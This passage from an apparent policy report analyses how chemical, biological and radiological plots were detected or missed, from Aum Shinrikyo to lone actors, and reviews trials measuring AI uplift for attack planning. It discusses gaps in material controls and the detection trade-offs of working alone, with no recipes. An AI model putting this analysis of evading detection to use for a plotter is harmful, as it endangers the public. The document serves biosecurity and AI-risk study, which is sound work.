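Officials have occasionally tested these controls by trying to get past them. The US Government Accountability Office has done so with radioactive material in three investigations. In 2007 its investigators obtained a licence they were not entitled to. In 2016 it reported success in one of three attempts. In 2022 it reported that its investigators had paid two sellers for material they had no right to buy, then refused the shipments on delivery.

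In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had tested DNA screening, with the FBI's approval, by ordering genetic fragments of a dangerous virus from 38 companies. Of these, 36 supplied the fragments. Screening was voluntary, so the companies broke no law.

These results suggest that a rule on paper may not give a high chance of detection at that step. They are weaker evidence about real plotters, because the auditors made only a handful of attempts and knew the system better than most terrorists would. The results also don't show how often a suspicious order led to a report, which matters more for detection than how often it led to a refusal. A seller who ships an order and then calls the police may expose the buyer, even though the sale counts as a failure in a test of whether sellers refuse suspicious orders.

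### Ordinary goods and people with access

Many substances that can hurt people have no such controls because households, farms and factories need them. They include common cleaning and industrial chemicals and some garden plants. Governments could require sellers to report odd purchases of these too, but this would be hard because so many buyers are innocent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that sellers report half of all plotters and one innocent customer in 10,000. For a specialist chemical with 10,000 buyers a year, they would send the police about one false report a year. For a household product with 20 million buyers, they would send about 2,000. Sellers would be equally likely to report a plotter in both cases, but in the second the report would be mixed in with about 2,000 false ones, and investigators may never reach it. A reporting duty therefore works best for materials that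 few people buy. A plot that uses only ordinary goods would mostly escape this kind of detection and would have to be discovered through talk, surveillance or luck.

Such plots can be deadly. START's database of individual perpetrators includes 12 people who each killed at least five others and together killed 203. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education.

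Controls on buyers also do little to stop people who already have access. Binder found a relatively high level of insider involvement in the criminal cases. Between 2015 and 2017, a criminal group in Hawaii released a fumigation chemical in nightclubs five times. The group owned a fumigation business and burgled competitors to get more of the chemical. The burglaries risked detection, but the group did not have to place an order that a supplier would find strange.

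Even an arrest may not reveal how a plotter got round the controls. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), a review of American strategy, notes that it is still unclear how a man named Detrixhe acquired a large amount of sodium cyanide. Without that information, regulators cannot tell whether a seller missed a warning sign or had none to notice.

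## Large programmes that had room to work: Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and Islamic State

Controls on materials reduce the danger only if somebody acts on the warnings they produce. Three groups spent years on chemical or biological weapons in places where the authorities could not or would not interfere. Researchers call such territory or legal protection a safe haven. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had legal protection as a registered religion. Al-Qaeda worked in Afghanistan under Taliban rule, and Islamic State worked in cities it governed. All three groups eventually came under pressure, so their cases also show how pressure affects a project already under way.

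### Aum's people and money

Aum began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s and became a registered religion in 1989. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. It used front companies to buy land and chemicals. It also bought a Russian military helicopter, and land in Australia where it hoped to mine uranium. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) put its assets at $1 billion.

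Much of what outsiders know about Aum Shinrikyo's weapons work comes from a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, which interviewed former members between 2008 and 2012. *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the Japanese edition of a study first published in 2011, lists 25 interviews with six people. Tomomasa Nakagawa, the leader's doctor, and Masami Tsuchiya, the chief chemist, gave 20 of them between them. Prison interviews lasted an hour at most, and the team could not record them. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, did not take part, so the account of his failures comes mostly from his colleagues.

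About a dozen of Aum's leaders did the most sensitive work and carried out the attacks themselves. About 100 members built and ran a factory for sarin, a nerve agent. If each of them had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of exposing the project each month, Grimes's formula would give a 63% monthly chance of exposure. But many of the members who helped probably didn't know what they were working on, and they had cut ties with their families. In 1989, Aum's leaders had also killed a member who wanted to leave and knew about a death they had covered up.

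Some people talked anyway, but the leaks did not lead to a prompt search. One follower gave the police a tip about the disappearance of Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who had opposed the cult. From autumn 1994, journalists received anonymous letters from someone who seemed to know Aum well.

### Five years of warnings

Aum's weapons work began in spring 1990, after its candidates lost badly in a parliamentary election and its leader, Shoko Asahara, turned against the public. The authorities received at least seven warnings before the Tokyo attack, one of them a few months before the work began.

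| Date | Warning | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1989 | An Aum badge in the home of Sakamoto, who had vanished with his wife and baby | Police went to question Aum 16 days after the killings, when Asahara was abroad |
| Autumn 1990 | A fraudulent land purchase | Police arrested three leaders but did not discover the weapons work |
| Mid-1993 | A foul smell and residue around Aum's Tokyo building | Police took samples but did not test them until 1995 |
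| September 1993 | Dangerous chemicals in members' luggage at Perth airport | Australia fined two members and later refused the group visas |
| July 1994 | A strange smell near Aum's compound west of Tokyo | Aum refused to let the police in, and they did not pursue the matter |
| By August 1994 | Purchases of chemicals that could be used to make sarin | Police traced them to an Aum front company |
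| November 1994 | A breakdown product of sarin in soil near the compound | Police planned a search |

The last three warnings came after Aum's sarin attack in Matsumoto in June 1994, which killed eight people. Aum wanted to stop three judges from ruling against it in a land dispute. The National Academies note that Aum's purchases had not attracted the authorities' attention before the attack.

If each of the seven warnings had had a 30% chance of prompting a thorough search, again an invented figure, Aum would have had only an 8% chance of getting past them all. But this calculation assumes that the warnings were independent, and some of the same obstacles held the police back again and again. The National Academies give most weight to a law that protected registered religions from investigation. Japan also had no law against making nerve agents. Aum sued its critics freely, starting more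 than 60 lawsuits within 18 months of its registration, according to Schreiber (2026), in *Could the Aum Supreme Truth’s deadly attack on the Tokyo subway have been averted?*

Takashi Kakimi took charge of criminal investigations at the National Police Agency in September 1993, the month of the incident at Perth airport. He told The Japan Times (2025) that his agency did not see Aum as dangerous at the time.

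### The search that came too late

By 16 November 1994 the police had laboratory evidence linking Aum's compound to sarin. Aum attacked the Tokyo subway 124 days later. The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025), based on interviews with Kakimi, gives the dates of the decisions in between.

On 25 November his bureau drew up a plan to search Aum's facilities within two to three months, using 600 investigators. Senior officials decided on 15 December that the plan was premature. On 24 February 1995 the bureau scheduled the search for early March and raised the number of investigators to about 3,000. Four days later Aum kidnapped a notary's employee in Tokyo, which brought the capital's large police force into the case. On 17 March the police effectively chose 22 March for the search. Aum attacked on 20 March, killing 14 people and injuring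 more than 6,000.

Kakimi says the police lacked the evidence to arrest the suspects in two kidnapping cases that were to justify the search. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a Nippon.com review of his 2025 book, adds that the police feared for their officers' lives and needed protective clothing from the military. Kakimi has an interest in explaining the delay, but he also blames his own indecision and thinks the search should have started sooner. The delay did harm even before the subway attack. Nakagawa's list of Aum's chemical attacks includes four with VX, another nerve agent, between early December and the end of January.

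Meanwhile, Aum had learned that a search was likely. On 1 January the *Yomiuri Shimbun* newspaper reported the sarin residue on its front page, and on 16 March a magazine said the police were preparing a major raid, probably by early May. Six Aum followers were serving in the Tokyo police, and one of them may also have tipped the cult off. The Japanese Ministry of Justice's *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* states that Asahara ordered the attack to prevent a raid. The Senate investigators add that Aum's leaders wanted time to flee or destroy evidence. The attack gained them very little, because the police searched on 22 March as planned.

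The threat of a raid therefore helped cause the attack but also made it less deadly. Aum had thrown away its purer sarin a few months earlier for fear of discovery, so it had to prepare a new batch in a hurry. The Senate investigators suggest that Aum had also destroyed the vehicle it used in Matsumoto, apparently because the smell at the compound had drawn police attention. Experts told the investigators that a better weapon could have killed tens of thousands, though that is a guess.

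Leaving Aum alone would not have been safe either. It had already killed people in Matsumoto when it was not expecting a raid, and Nakagawa believed it could have mass-produced sarin within a few more years. Aum seems to have been most dangerous when it could see pressure building but was still able to act. The police had some reason to fear searching earlier, because Aum may still have had its purer sarin in November.

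### Poor technique and fear of discovery

Police played no part in many of Aum's failures. In 1990 it sprayed what it believed to be botulinum toxin, a powerful poison made by bacteria, around Tokyo and two American naval bases. Nakagawa put the number of releases at 20 to 40. Nobody fell ill and the authorities noticed nothing. Aum tried anthrax in 1993 but probably never had a dangerous strain. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) attributes the failures to difficult science and a paranoid, fantasy-prone organisation badly suited to it.

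Fear of the police caused other setbacks. After the arrests over the land purchase in autumn 1990, Aum expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, although the police were investigating only fraud and did not know about the weapons. It did not return to serious biological work until 1992. In 1993 Aum also stopped spraying from its Tokyo building after the neighbours complained and the police came to ask questions. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as calling paranoia "an important disruptive factor" in such programmes.

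The mathematical models treat discovery as an event that either happens or does not. But Aum twice stopped work or destroyed stock because it expected to be discovered. Neither case was an interdiction, so a count of interdictions would leave out these effects.

The need for secrecy also made poor technique worse. Aum often built its own equipment when it could have bought something better, partly for secrecy and partly, Danzig and colleagues think, because it expected this to be cheaper and faster. Leaders gave jobs to trusted members instead of looking outside for specialists. Endo, for example, had trained with viruses but ran a programme that used bacteria. When an attack failed, he blamed the spraying equipment while others blamed the bacteria, and they had no independent expert to ask.

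Rank mattered more than skill in the chemical programme too. Tsuchiya told the interviewers that his superiors forced him to use a worse production method because he was too junior to object. Aum built the factory in a rush. It had a serious accident in July 1994 and stopped running that December because the process was dangerous and hard to control. The factory never mass-produced sarin, and all the sarin Aum used came from laboratory work. Danzig and colleagues had to correct their first edition on this last point.

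This makes it harder to predict how much AI would have helped Aum. The cult had little trouble finding technical information, so easier access might not have helped much. Aum could have asked an AI system for a second opinion without the risk of approaching an outsider, which would have eased Levi's trade-off between secrecy and skill. But Aum's leaders ignored their own chemist, and they might have ignored an AI system's advice too.

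Danzig and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists need weeks, biologists need months and nuclear terrorists need years. Aum took much longer. Its biological work went on for about three years, not counting the interruption, and failed. The rule may describe competent people whose first attempts mostly succeed, but a group that has to learn by trial and error will be exposed to detection for longer.

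### Al-Qaeda's laboratories in Afghanistan

Al-Qaeda's biological programme was much smaller. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, proposed it in 1999. In a memo that a journalist found on a computer in Kabul after the Taliban fell, he wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of such weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Bleek reports that Asahara, after his own failures, decided that the Americans had exaggerated similar warnings to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

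Zawahiri first relied on Rauf Ahmad, a Pakistani microbiologist who travelled to Europe to look for materials and contacts. In 2001 Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with an American degree in biology, took over much of the work. According to the 9/11 Commission, he spent several months trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar airport. Separately, at a camp in eastern Afghanistan, an Egyptian known as Abu Khabab al-Masri tested poisons on animals and taught recruits about them.

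Al-Qaeda lost its laboratories and its protection in the invasion that began in October 2001. Malaysian police arrested Sufaat when he came home in December, and Pakistan detained Ahmad. In 2003 the authorities captured Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September attacks, and Hambali, the Indonesian militant who had introduced Sufaat to Zawahiri. An American strike killed Abu Khabab in Pakistan in 2008. Al-Qaeda remained interested in these weapons, but investigators have not found a comparable laboratory since.

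Al-Qaeda's laboratory lost its haven because the United States invaded Afghanistan in response to the September 11 attacks, not because American agencies had discovered the biological programme. The laboratory had largely escaped detection. In 2005 a presidential commission on intelligence, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, concluded that the agencies had underestimated the programme before the war.

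Analysts still disagree about how close al-Qaeda came to a weapon. The commission called the programme extensive and well organised, and concluded that al-Qaeda had the equipment for limited production of a pathogen identified only as "Agent X". Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist at the University of Maryland, argued that captured documents gave no evidence that al-Qaeda had ever obtained a dangerous strain. Both could be right, since a group can organise staff and buy equipment before it has anything harmful to grow. The commission saw secret evidence that critics could not check. Aum's record supports the sceptics, because Aum had more money, staff and equipment and still failed. But Aum then moved to chemical weapons and succeeded, so al-Qaeda might not have kept failing either.

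### Islamic State's chemical weapons

In 2006 and 2007, Islamic State's predecessor in Iraq attacked people with chlorine, an industrial chemical. Islamic State had more opportunities after it captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, in June 2014 and gained control of university laboratories, factories and a large population that included former government scientists. It could recruit openly, and because it ran the police, it had no reason to fear that a local shopkeeper would report it.

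Islamic State's enemies soon learned of its chemical weapons work. In January 2015 an air strike near Mosul killed Abu Malik, a leading expert in the programme and a chemical engineer who had worked in Saddam Hussein's weapons programme. The American military said it expected his death to disrupt the group's chemical work only temporarily, and it was right. Investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later held Islamic State responsible for an attack with sulphur mustard, a blistering agent, on the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015, about seven months after his death.

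American forces captured another senior figure, Sleiman al-Afari, in early 2016 and bombed a suspected chemical weapons plant near Mosul that September. By November the analysis company IHS Markit had counted at least 52 chemical attacks by Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, 19 of them around Mosul.

Iraqi forces cut Mosul off in early 2017 and recaptured it in July. Columb Strack, an analyst at the company, wrote in the *CTC Sentinel* that October that he knew of no chemical attacks outside Mosul after the city was cut off. He inferred that Islamic State had made its chemical weapons there and had not managed to set up production elsewhere. His explanation is plausible because the group, though in retreat, was still carrying out many conventional attacks. The strikes and the ground campaign overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate. Still, the programme continued after the strike on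 Abu Malik, and there is little sign of it after the loss of Mosul.

A group can send advice abroad more easily than it can move a factory. The Sydney cell of 2017 received guidance from an Islamic State contact overseas, but it had no haven to work in.

### Comparing the three programmes

| | Aum Shinrikyo | Al-Qaeda | Islamic State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main years of work | 1990–1995, with an interruption from late 1990 | 1999–2001 | 2014–2017 |
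| People | About a dozen leaders, with about 100 members at the sarin factory | A few specialists | Number unknown, including former Iraqi government scientists |
| Safe haven | Legal protection and cautious police | A friendly government | Its own territory |
| Result | Deadly nerve agent attacks, no working biological weapon | Tests of poisons on animals, no known biological weapon | Dozens of attacks with chlorine or sulphur mustard |
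| What ended it | Mass raids and arrests after the Tokyo attack | Invasion, then arrests | Strikes and the loss of Mosul |

Aum and al-Qaeda each had a haven and long periods with little police interference, yet neither is known to have produced a working biological weapon. A lack of skill seems to have held these projects back more than detection did. An AI system that improved a protected group's technique could therefore be dangerous even if it made the group no harder to detect.

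The pressure that ended the programmes was also much greater than in an ordinary police investigation. Japanese police carried out more than 500 raids and arrested 398 Aum followers in under six months. Even so, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reports that Aum members left a device meant to release cyanide gas in a Tokyo station on 5 May, and that police did not arrest Asahara until 16 May.

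These three cases cannot show how much a haven improves a group's chances. Researchers study these groups because they were unusually ambitious, and many other armed groups have held territory without any known attempt to make such weapons. Havens also brought money, buildings and recruits, so freedom from the police was only one of their advantages. The best evidence that police pressure itself slows a project comes from Aum in 1990, when the group stopped work after three arrests, although its members and goal had not changed. But Aum was exceptionally suspicious, and a calmer group might have realised that the police were interested only in the land.

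## Small projects in policed countries: those stopped and those missed

Aum had money, a compound and a law that kept the police away. Someone working alone or with a few others in a policed country has none of these, and often has to buy materials and find help from people who could report him. Police have stopped some of these projects within weeks of a strange purchase but missed others for years. Whether they caught a project might have depended on how long the work took, how many people knew, what the plotters bought, or whether anyone acted on a warning.

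### Cologne, 2018

On 12 June 2018 police in Cologne arrested Sief Allah H., a Tunisian supporter of Islamic State, and found 84 milligrams of ricin in the flat he shared with his German wife, Yasmin H. According to DW's *Ricin attack plot trial begins in Germany* (2019), he had tried and failed to reach Syria in 2017, and the couple then looked into explosives before choosing a poison. He made those attempts in the autumn, so the project probably lasted nine months at most.

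Police dealt with him several times in those months without learning of the plan. In December 2017 he reported his passport lost, and officers suspected that he wanted to hide a journey to a war zone. A member of the public also warned the authorities that he probably sympathised with Islamic State. In January Yasmin H. accused him of domestic violence after an argument about religion, and police ordered him to stay away for at least ten days. She withdrew the complaint less than three weeks later. If she already knew of the plan, she kept it from the police even when she reported him for violence.

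In May he ordered at least 1,000 castor seeds, the source of ricin, and a foreign intelligence agency noticed the order. DW identifies the agency as the CIA, but a German security official said it was British. German officers tapped his phone, watched him around the clock and arrested him within weeks. No account credits the seller with reporting the order. Castor seeds have many innocent buyers and fall outside the EU's reporting rules on explosives precursors, so the case is better evidence that intelligence monitoring works than that those rules do. The earlier reports probably helped too, because they gave the Germans a reason to take one odd order seriously.

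At least two online contacts knew what he was doing. Prosecutors alleged that one advised him on the poison and the other on explosives. In March 2020 a court sentenced him to ten years. He admitted building a bomb but denied planning to attack Germany, according to Digital Journal's *Tunisian handed ten years for ricin bomb plot in Germany*. His wife, Yasmin H., denied plotting with him, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *German Wife of Tunisian Convicted of Ricin Bomb Plot Denies Helping Him*. Business Recorder reported that the court jailed her for eight years.

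The judge said the couple had obtained enough ricin to kill up to 13,500 people. That figure counts theoretical doses and is a poor guide to how many people a bomb would have poisoned. Police found bomb parts but no finished weapon, and a German official thought that making ricin work in a bomb would be very difficult. The arrests may therefore have stopped a poison weapon that would have failed, although an ordinary bomb with the 250 metal balls in the flat could still have killed people.

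In a later German case, an American warning came before the suspects had any poison. The Jamestown Foundation's *Ricin's Round Two* reports that the FBI alerted German police on 30 December 2022 to an alleged plot by two brothers, and that police arrested them eight days later. The brothers had reportedly postponed an attack planned for New Year's Eve because they lacked a crucial substance. Without that delay, police would have had about a day to act on the warning.

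Another German suspect got further. The Dresden public prosecutor's office (Staatsanwaltschaft Dresden) charged a 17-year-old with making three ampoules of a mixture containing ricin in December 2024, in an attic laboratory at his parents' house. If the charge is right, he reached on his own a stage that the Cologne couple reached with advice from abroad.

### Glendon Crawford

Crawford, an industrial mechanic in New York State, wanted to turn an industrial X-ray machine into a weapon for killing Muslims. *Saratoga County Man Sentenced to 30 Years for Plot to Kill Muslims* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of New York, 2016) describes how he looked for backers. In April 2012 he asked Jewish organisations for money, telling them his targets were "enemies of Israel". He also drove to North Carolina to seek backing from senior members of the Ku Klux Klan. Citizens reported him, and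 FBI agents posing as businessmen with Klan connections offered to help.

The sting ended on 18 June 2013, 14 months after Crawford's first known approach. By then his accomplice, Eric Feight, had built a remote control, and the agents had supplied a machine they had made harmless. A court later sentenced Crawford to 30 years and Feight to just over eight.

Crawford claimed entrapment, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected the claim in *United States v. Crawford* (2017) because he had thought of the weapon himself and had brought the agents detailed plans and a list of targets he had scouted. That makes his case better evidence of detection than the Newburgh sting, in which the informant was involved before there was any plan. But the FBI supplied parts and money, and the court did not have to decide whether Crawford could have finished the weapon without them. His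 lawyer then asked the Supreme Court to review the entrapment ruling (Reilly 2018, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

Crawford told the agents that he had been "hunting for years" for components. He may have been boasting, but if he was telling the truth, he went unnoticed for years while he worked alone without success, then came to the authorities' attention once he asked for help. He needed money, a machine and someone who understood electronics. A chatbot might have supplied some of Feight's knowledge of electronics, but Crawford would still have had to ask someone for money.

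### Gujarat, 2025

On 7 November 2025 the anti-terrorism police of Gujarat, a state in western India, arrested Syed Ahmed Mohiuddin, a doctor from Hyderabad. They found pistols, ammunition and four litres of castor oil in his car. South First's *NIA files charges against three, including Hyderabad doctor, over bioterrorism conspiracy* (2026) reports that India's National Investigation Agency charged him and two other men in May 2026 with planning to poison people in public places for Islamic State. A court refused him bail that August. Most of what follows is the prosecution's account, which has not been tested at trial.

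Gujarat Samachar reported that the prosecutor at the bail hearing dated Mohiuddin's first contact with a foreign handler to 2025, which would make the project less than eleven months old when police ended it. But in Deccan Chronicle's *Gujarat ATS Unravels Ricin Poison Terror Plot*, a senior official said that the agencies had been aware of the suspects since 2024 and that the suspects had links to a man police arrested that year. Both accounts could be true, in which case the first warning would have come before the project began and concerned the suspects' associates. A confidential tip-off led to the arrest, and officials have not said who gave it.

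The handler, the two co-accused and perhaps others whom Mohiuddin allegedly recruited knew at least part of the plan. His family apparently did not know, as he had told them he was travelling on business, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat ATS foils Hyderabad doctor’s bio-terror plot disguised as business trip*.

Soon after the arrest, an official told ThePrint that the suspects had started making ricin but had not finished. He did not know how they meant to use it, although they had visited three possible targets. By May the charge was mass poisoning. Investigators may have learned more from the suspects' phones by then, but the plan may have been less definite than the charge implies.

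Officers caught Mohiuddin carrying illegal guns on a trip to collect money, and they searched his home laboratory only afterwards. His medical training may have helped him work on the poison alone, but he still depended on other people for cash and weapons, and better technical advice would not have changed that.

### Anders Breivik and the customs list

On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik killed eight people with a car bomb in Oslo and another 69 in an attack on a youth camp on the island of Utøya. He worked alone and told nobody. His practical preparations took about a year. He looked for guns in Prague in late summer 2010 and later bought them legally in Norway. In spring 2011 he rented a farm, where he spent about eleven weeks on the bomb. His mother, whom he had been living with, told investigators afterwards that his behaviour had become strange.

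The government appointed the 22 July Commission to examine what had gone wrong, and it reported in August 2012. It found that the Police Security Service (PST), Norway's domestic intelligence agency, had left a list from Norwegian customs untouched for months after receiving it in late 2010. The list came from an international project to track ingredients for explosives and named people who had bought goods from a Polish chemical supplier. Breivik was on it because of an order worth about 120 kroner, or $20.

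The commission concluded that PST could have learned of Breivik before the attacks if it had worked better and looked more broadly, but did not find that PST could and should have prevented them. This seems right, because a $20 order is weak evidence and most of the people on the list were presumably harmless. Even a prompt check in December might have cleared him, because he had not yet rented the farm and his guns were legal, though officers visiting in June would have found a bomb under construction.

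Still, PST had only a few dozen names to check, far fewer than the thousands of false reports a rule on household goods might produce. The police also had records of Breivik's gun purchases, which an officer could have compared with the customs list. Detection had worked as intended up to that point, since customs noticed Breivik's order and the information reached the right agency. The failure occurred inside the agency, and the commission traced many of the wider failures around the attacks to leadership and working culture more than to a lack of resources.

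### Theodore Kaczynski

Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who lived alone in a cabin in Montana, sent or planted 16 bombs between May 1978 and April 1995, killing three people and injuring 23. The FBI led a task force that eventually had more than 150 full-time members, but for most of that period it had no seller, helper or confidant who could name him.

A witness saw Kaczynski in Salt Lake City in February 1987, and police circulated a sketch. His next bomb came in June 1993. Fear of discovery may explain part of the gap, as it explains why Aum interrupted its work in 1990, but Kaczynski also spent those years experimenting.

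In September 1995 *The Washington Post* published Kaczynski's 35,000-word essay against industrial society. He had demanded its publication in return for an end to the killing. His brother David and David's wife, Linda Patrik, recognised the ideas and phrasing. David gave old letters to the FBI, and agents arrested Kaczynski on 3 April 1996.

He had lasted almost 18 years after his first bomb. With a constant detection hazard of 2% a month, his chance of lasting that long would have been about 1%, so his real hazard was probably lower. But we know his name partly because he lasted, and other equally careful bombers may have been caught sooner. He also made a series of small bombs, so his case is better evidence of how long a solitary person can stay hidden than of how long one large project can.

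### Confidants who stayed silent

Breivik and Kaczynski told nobody, while everyone in the three stopped cases told somebody. A study of three American far-right radiological cases since 2008 complicates that contrast. One is Crawford's, but in the other two the authorities found radioactive material only after a killing in the suspect's home.

In December 2008, in Maine, Amber Cummings shot her husband James, a Nazi sympathiser, while he slept. Investigators then found radioactive material in the house, along with literature and components for a radiological device. James had spoken to Amber about "dirty bombs", which use explosives to scatter radioactive material. In May 2017, in Florida, a flatmate of Brandon Russell, the leader of the neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen Division, killed their two other flatmates. Police searched the flat and found explosives and traces of radioactive substances.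 A court later jailed Russell for five years on explosives charges.

The study found that some of the men in these cases had obtained materials without prompting the authorities to intervene. None of them plotted within a large, hierarchical group, but all had links to people with similar views and had allegedly discussed their plans with others. Confiding in someone therefore does not guarantee discovery. The confidant may share the plotter's views, fear him or not believe he is serious.

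These cases are weaker evidence that anyone can obtain a dangerous radiation source. Officials said the material in the Cummings house was no threat, and the traces Russell had were probably too small to justify a charge of illegal possession. The Washington Post has described members of two neo-Nazi groups, Atomwaffen and the National Socialist Movement, as having tried to get nuclear materials to cause harm, which makes these projects sound more advanced than they were. Neither man is known to have sought a powerful source, so these cases barely tested the strictest controls. Serious attempts seem to be rare. An article from the Federation of American Scientists, building on a 2009 study, counted only 19 radiological incidents by non-state actors of any kind. At most three were terrorist uses of harmful material, and none of those caused casualties.

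### What separated the stopped from the missed

| Case | Length | Who knew | First warning | Stage reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cologne | Probably nine months at most | Wife and at least two online contacts | Report about his views, then an odd order | Some poison, no finished bomb |
| Crawford | 14 months from his first known approach | Accomplice and the people he asked for money | Reports from citizens | Remote control, plus a harmless machine from the FBI |
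| Gujarat | Less than eleven months, by the prosecution's account | Handler, two co-accused and perhaps recruits | Links to an earlier suspect, by one official's account | Unfinished poison |
| Breivik | About a year | Nobody | Order on a customs list | Attack |
| Kaczynski | Almost 18 years from his first bomb | Nobody | The first bomb | 16 bombs |

Length does not clearly distinguish the projects police stopped from those they missed. Breivik took about as long as the plotters police stopped, and Kaczynski took far longer. The comparison is also imperfect because arrests cut the stopped projects short.

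The number of confidants fits the outcomes better. Crawford exposed himself by asking for support, and the Gujarat suspects had links to a man the police already knew. But in Cologne neither the wife nor the online advisers are known to have reported anything, and the Cummings and Russell cases show that people can hear about a project and do nothing.

Cologne and Oslo are the most useful cases to compare, because in both a government agency noticed an online order before any attack. The German authorities acted within weeks, but Norway's PST did not. The German order was more suspicious, since 1,000 castor seeds are harder to explain than a $20 purchase, and the authorities already had a file on the suspect. Even so, the cases differed more in how the agencies responded to the warning than in how exposed the plotters were.

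In the step model, a step leads to discovery only if someone notices it, the information reaches the authorities, and they act in time. If each of these had a 50% chance (an invented figure), the step would carry a 12.5% risk of discovery. An agency that always acted in time would double that risk to 25% without any new rule or sensor.

Five famous cases cannot show how much each factor matters in general. *Investigating Terrorism from the Extreme Right* (Ravndal and Bjørgo, 2018) discusses how hard it is to gather reliable data on far-right violence. Projects that attract little notice are even harder to count.

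### What a lone worker gives up

Working alone certainly removes the risk that an accomplice talks. START's figures, in which lone wolves succeeded far more often than other plotters, could be read as showing that it removes most of the detection risk. But working alone also slowed Breivik and Kaczynski and limited what they attempted. Breivik told his trial in 2012 that he had wanted to use three car bombs, but that building a bomb had proved much harder than he expected, so he settled for one and a shooting. He had also written at length about CBRN weapons but used none. Kaczynski did not kill anyone until December 1985, more than seven years after his first bomb.

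Working alone also takes longer, which prolongs exposure to every risk except betrayal. Suppose a project needs twelve months of one person's labour. Neighbours and chance encounters with the police create a background hazard of 0.1 a month, and each person involved adds 0.03 a month by talking or making mistakes. A lone worker has a 21% chance of escaping detection. Three people who split the work evenly would finish in four months, with a 47% chance. Their total risk from talk and mistakes is the same as the lone worker's, because the project still takes twelve months of labour, but their background risk is a third as large because they finish in a third of the time.

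Those three people first have to find one another. If each of two recruits had a 20% chance of going to the police when approached, the group's chance of escape would fall to 30%. At 40%, it would fall to 17%, below the lone worker's. All these figures are invented, and real work rarely divides so neatly, but they show that the relative safety of working alone depends on how likely recruits are to report an approach, which communities and police can influence. Crawford's approaches to strangers suggest that reporting can be quite likely. The Cologne case suggests that it is much less likely when the helper is a spouse or a committed supporter abroad.

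If AI halved the labour in this example, the lone worker's chance of escape would rise from 21% to 46%, almost as high as the group's before recruiting. Halving the labour is a generous assumption. A chatbot could stand in for the advisers in the Cologne case more easily than for Yasmin H., who according to prosecutors let her husband use her online payment account, or for the men who allegedly delivered money and guns in Gujarat. Much of Breivik's farm work was physical, and advice would have shortened it only by preventing mistakes.

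## Experiments on whether AI speeds up weapons work

Researchers have begun to measure how much work AI saves by having volunteers plan imaginary attacks or practise laboratory skills on harmless material. So far, AI has helped novices much more with on-screen questions than with laboratory work. None of these experiments observed whether AI made a project harder to discover, and only one team, led by Amazon researchers, seems to have asked experts to estimate that effect.

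### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial compares people who can use AI with people who cannot. Researchers randomly assign volunteers, usually novices, to the two groups. Both groups get the same task and internet access. Assessors then score the work, ideally without knowing who had AI. A planning trial may last a day, while a laboratory trial can take two months.

The results of these experiments depend heavily on what the comparison group is allowed to use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, some using a new model called Beam and others using an existing model, Kimi K3. The Beam group scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even a firm result would have shown only that Beam added little to the help already available from Kimi K3, and both models could still be much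 more useful to a plotter than a search engine.

### Plans on paper

The first trials found little benefit from AI. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared biological attack plans from 15 teams, some with AI and some with only the internet, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the improvement in that test as mild at most and not statistically significant. Both studies used models from 2023.

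Trials of newer models have found larger effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2025 trial by Anthropic in which people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. The ratio for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.70. Each group had only eight to ten people. The ratio also doesn't show how close the plans came to working, since it would be about the same if scores rose from 10% to 25% or from 30% to 76%.

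Anthropic has also tested experts. In its 2026 results, PhD biologists who used AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even their best plans were not fully workable.

AI also greatly improved novices' accuracy on biology questions answered at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4. On one test, which asked for long answers about virology, novices with AI did no better than novices without it.

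Gupta and colleagues ran the largest planning trial themselves. They recruited 527 people with little or no relevant training and gave each a fictional attacker's life story, a material, a target and a budget, which was $7,500 in most cases. One group planned for six hours with an unreleased AI model. The other two groups planned with only the internet, and one of them came back for four hours to revise its plans with AI. Sixty-seven experts rated the plans without knowing which had involved AI. Technical experts judged the science, and operational experts, who knew about terrorism or policing, judged the rest.

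The researchers called an improvement material only if it was statistically significant, came to at least 10% of the rating scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch with AI and in revised ones. Only the radiological plans improved materially. The table gives the experts' average estimates of the chance that an AI-assisted plan would deliver the weapon.

| Type of plan | Technical experts | Operational experts | Real cases that got that far | Material improvement from AI |
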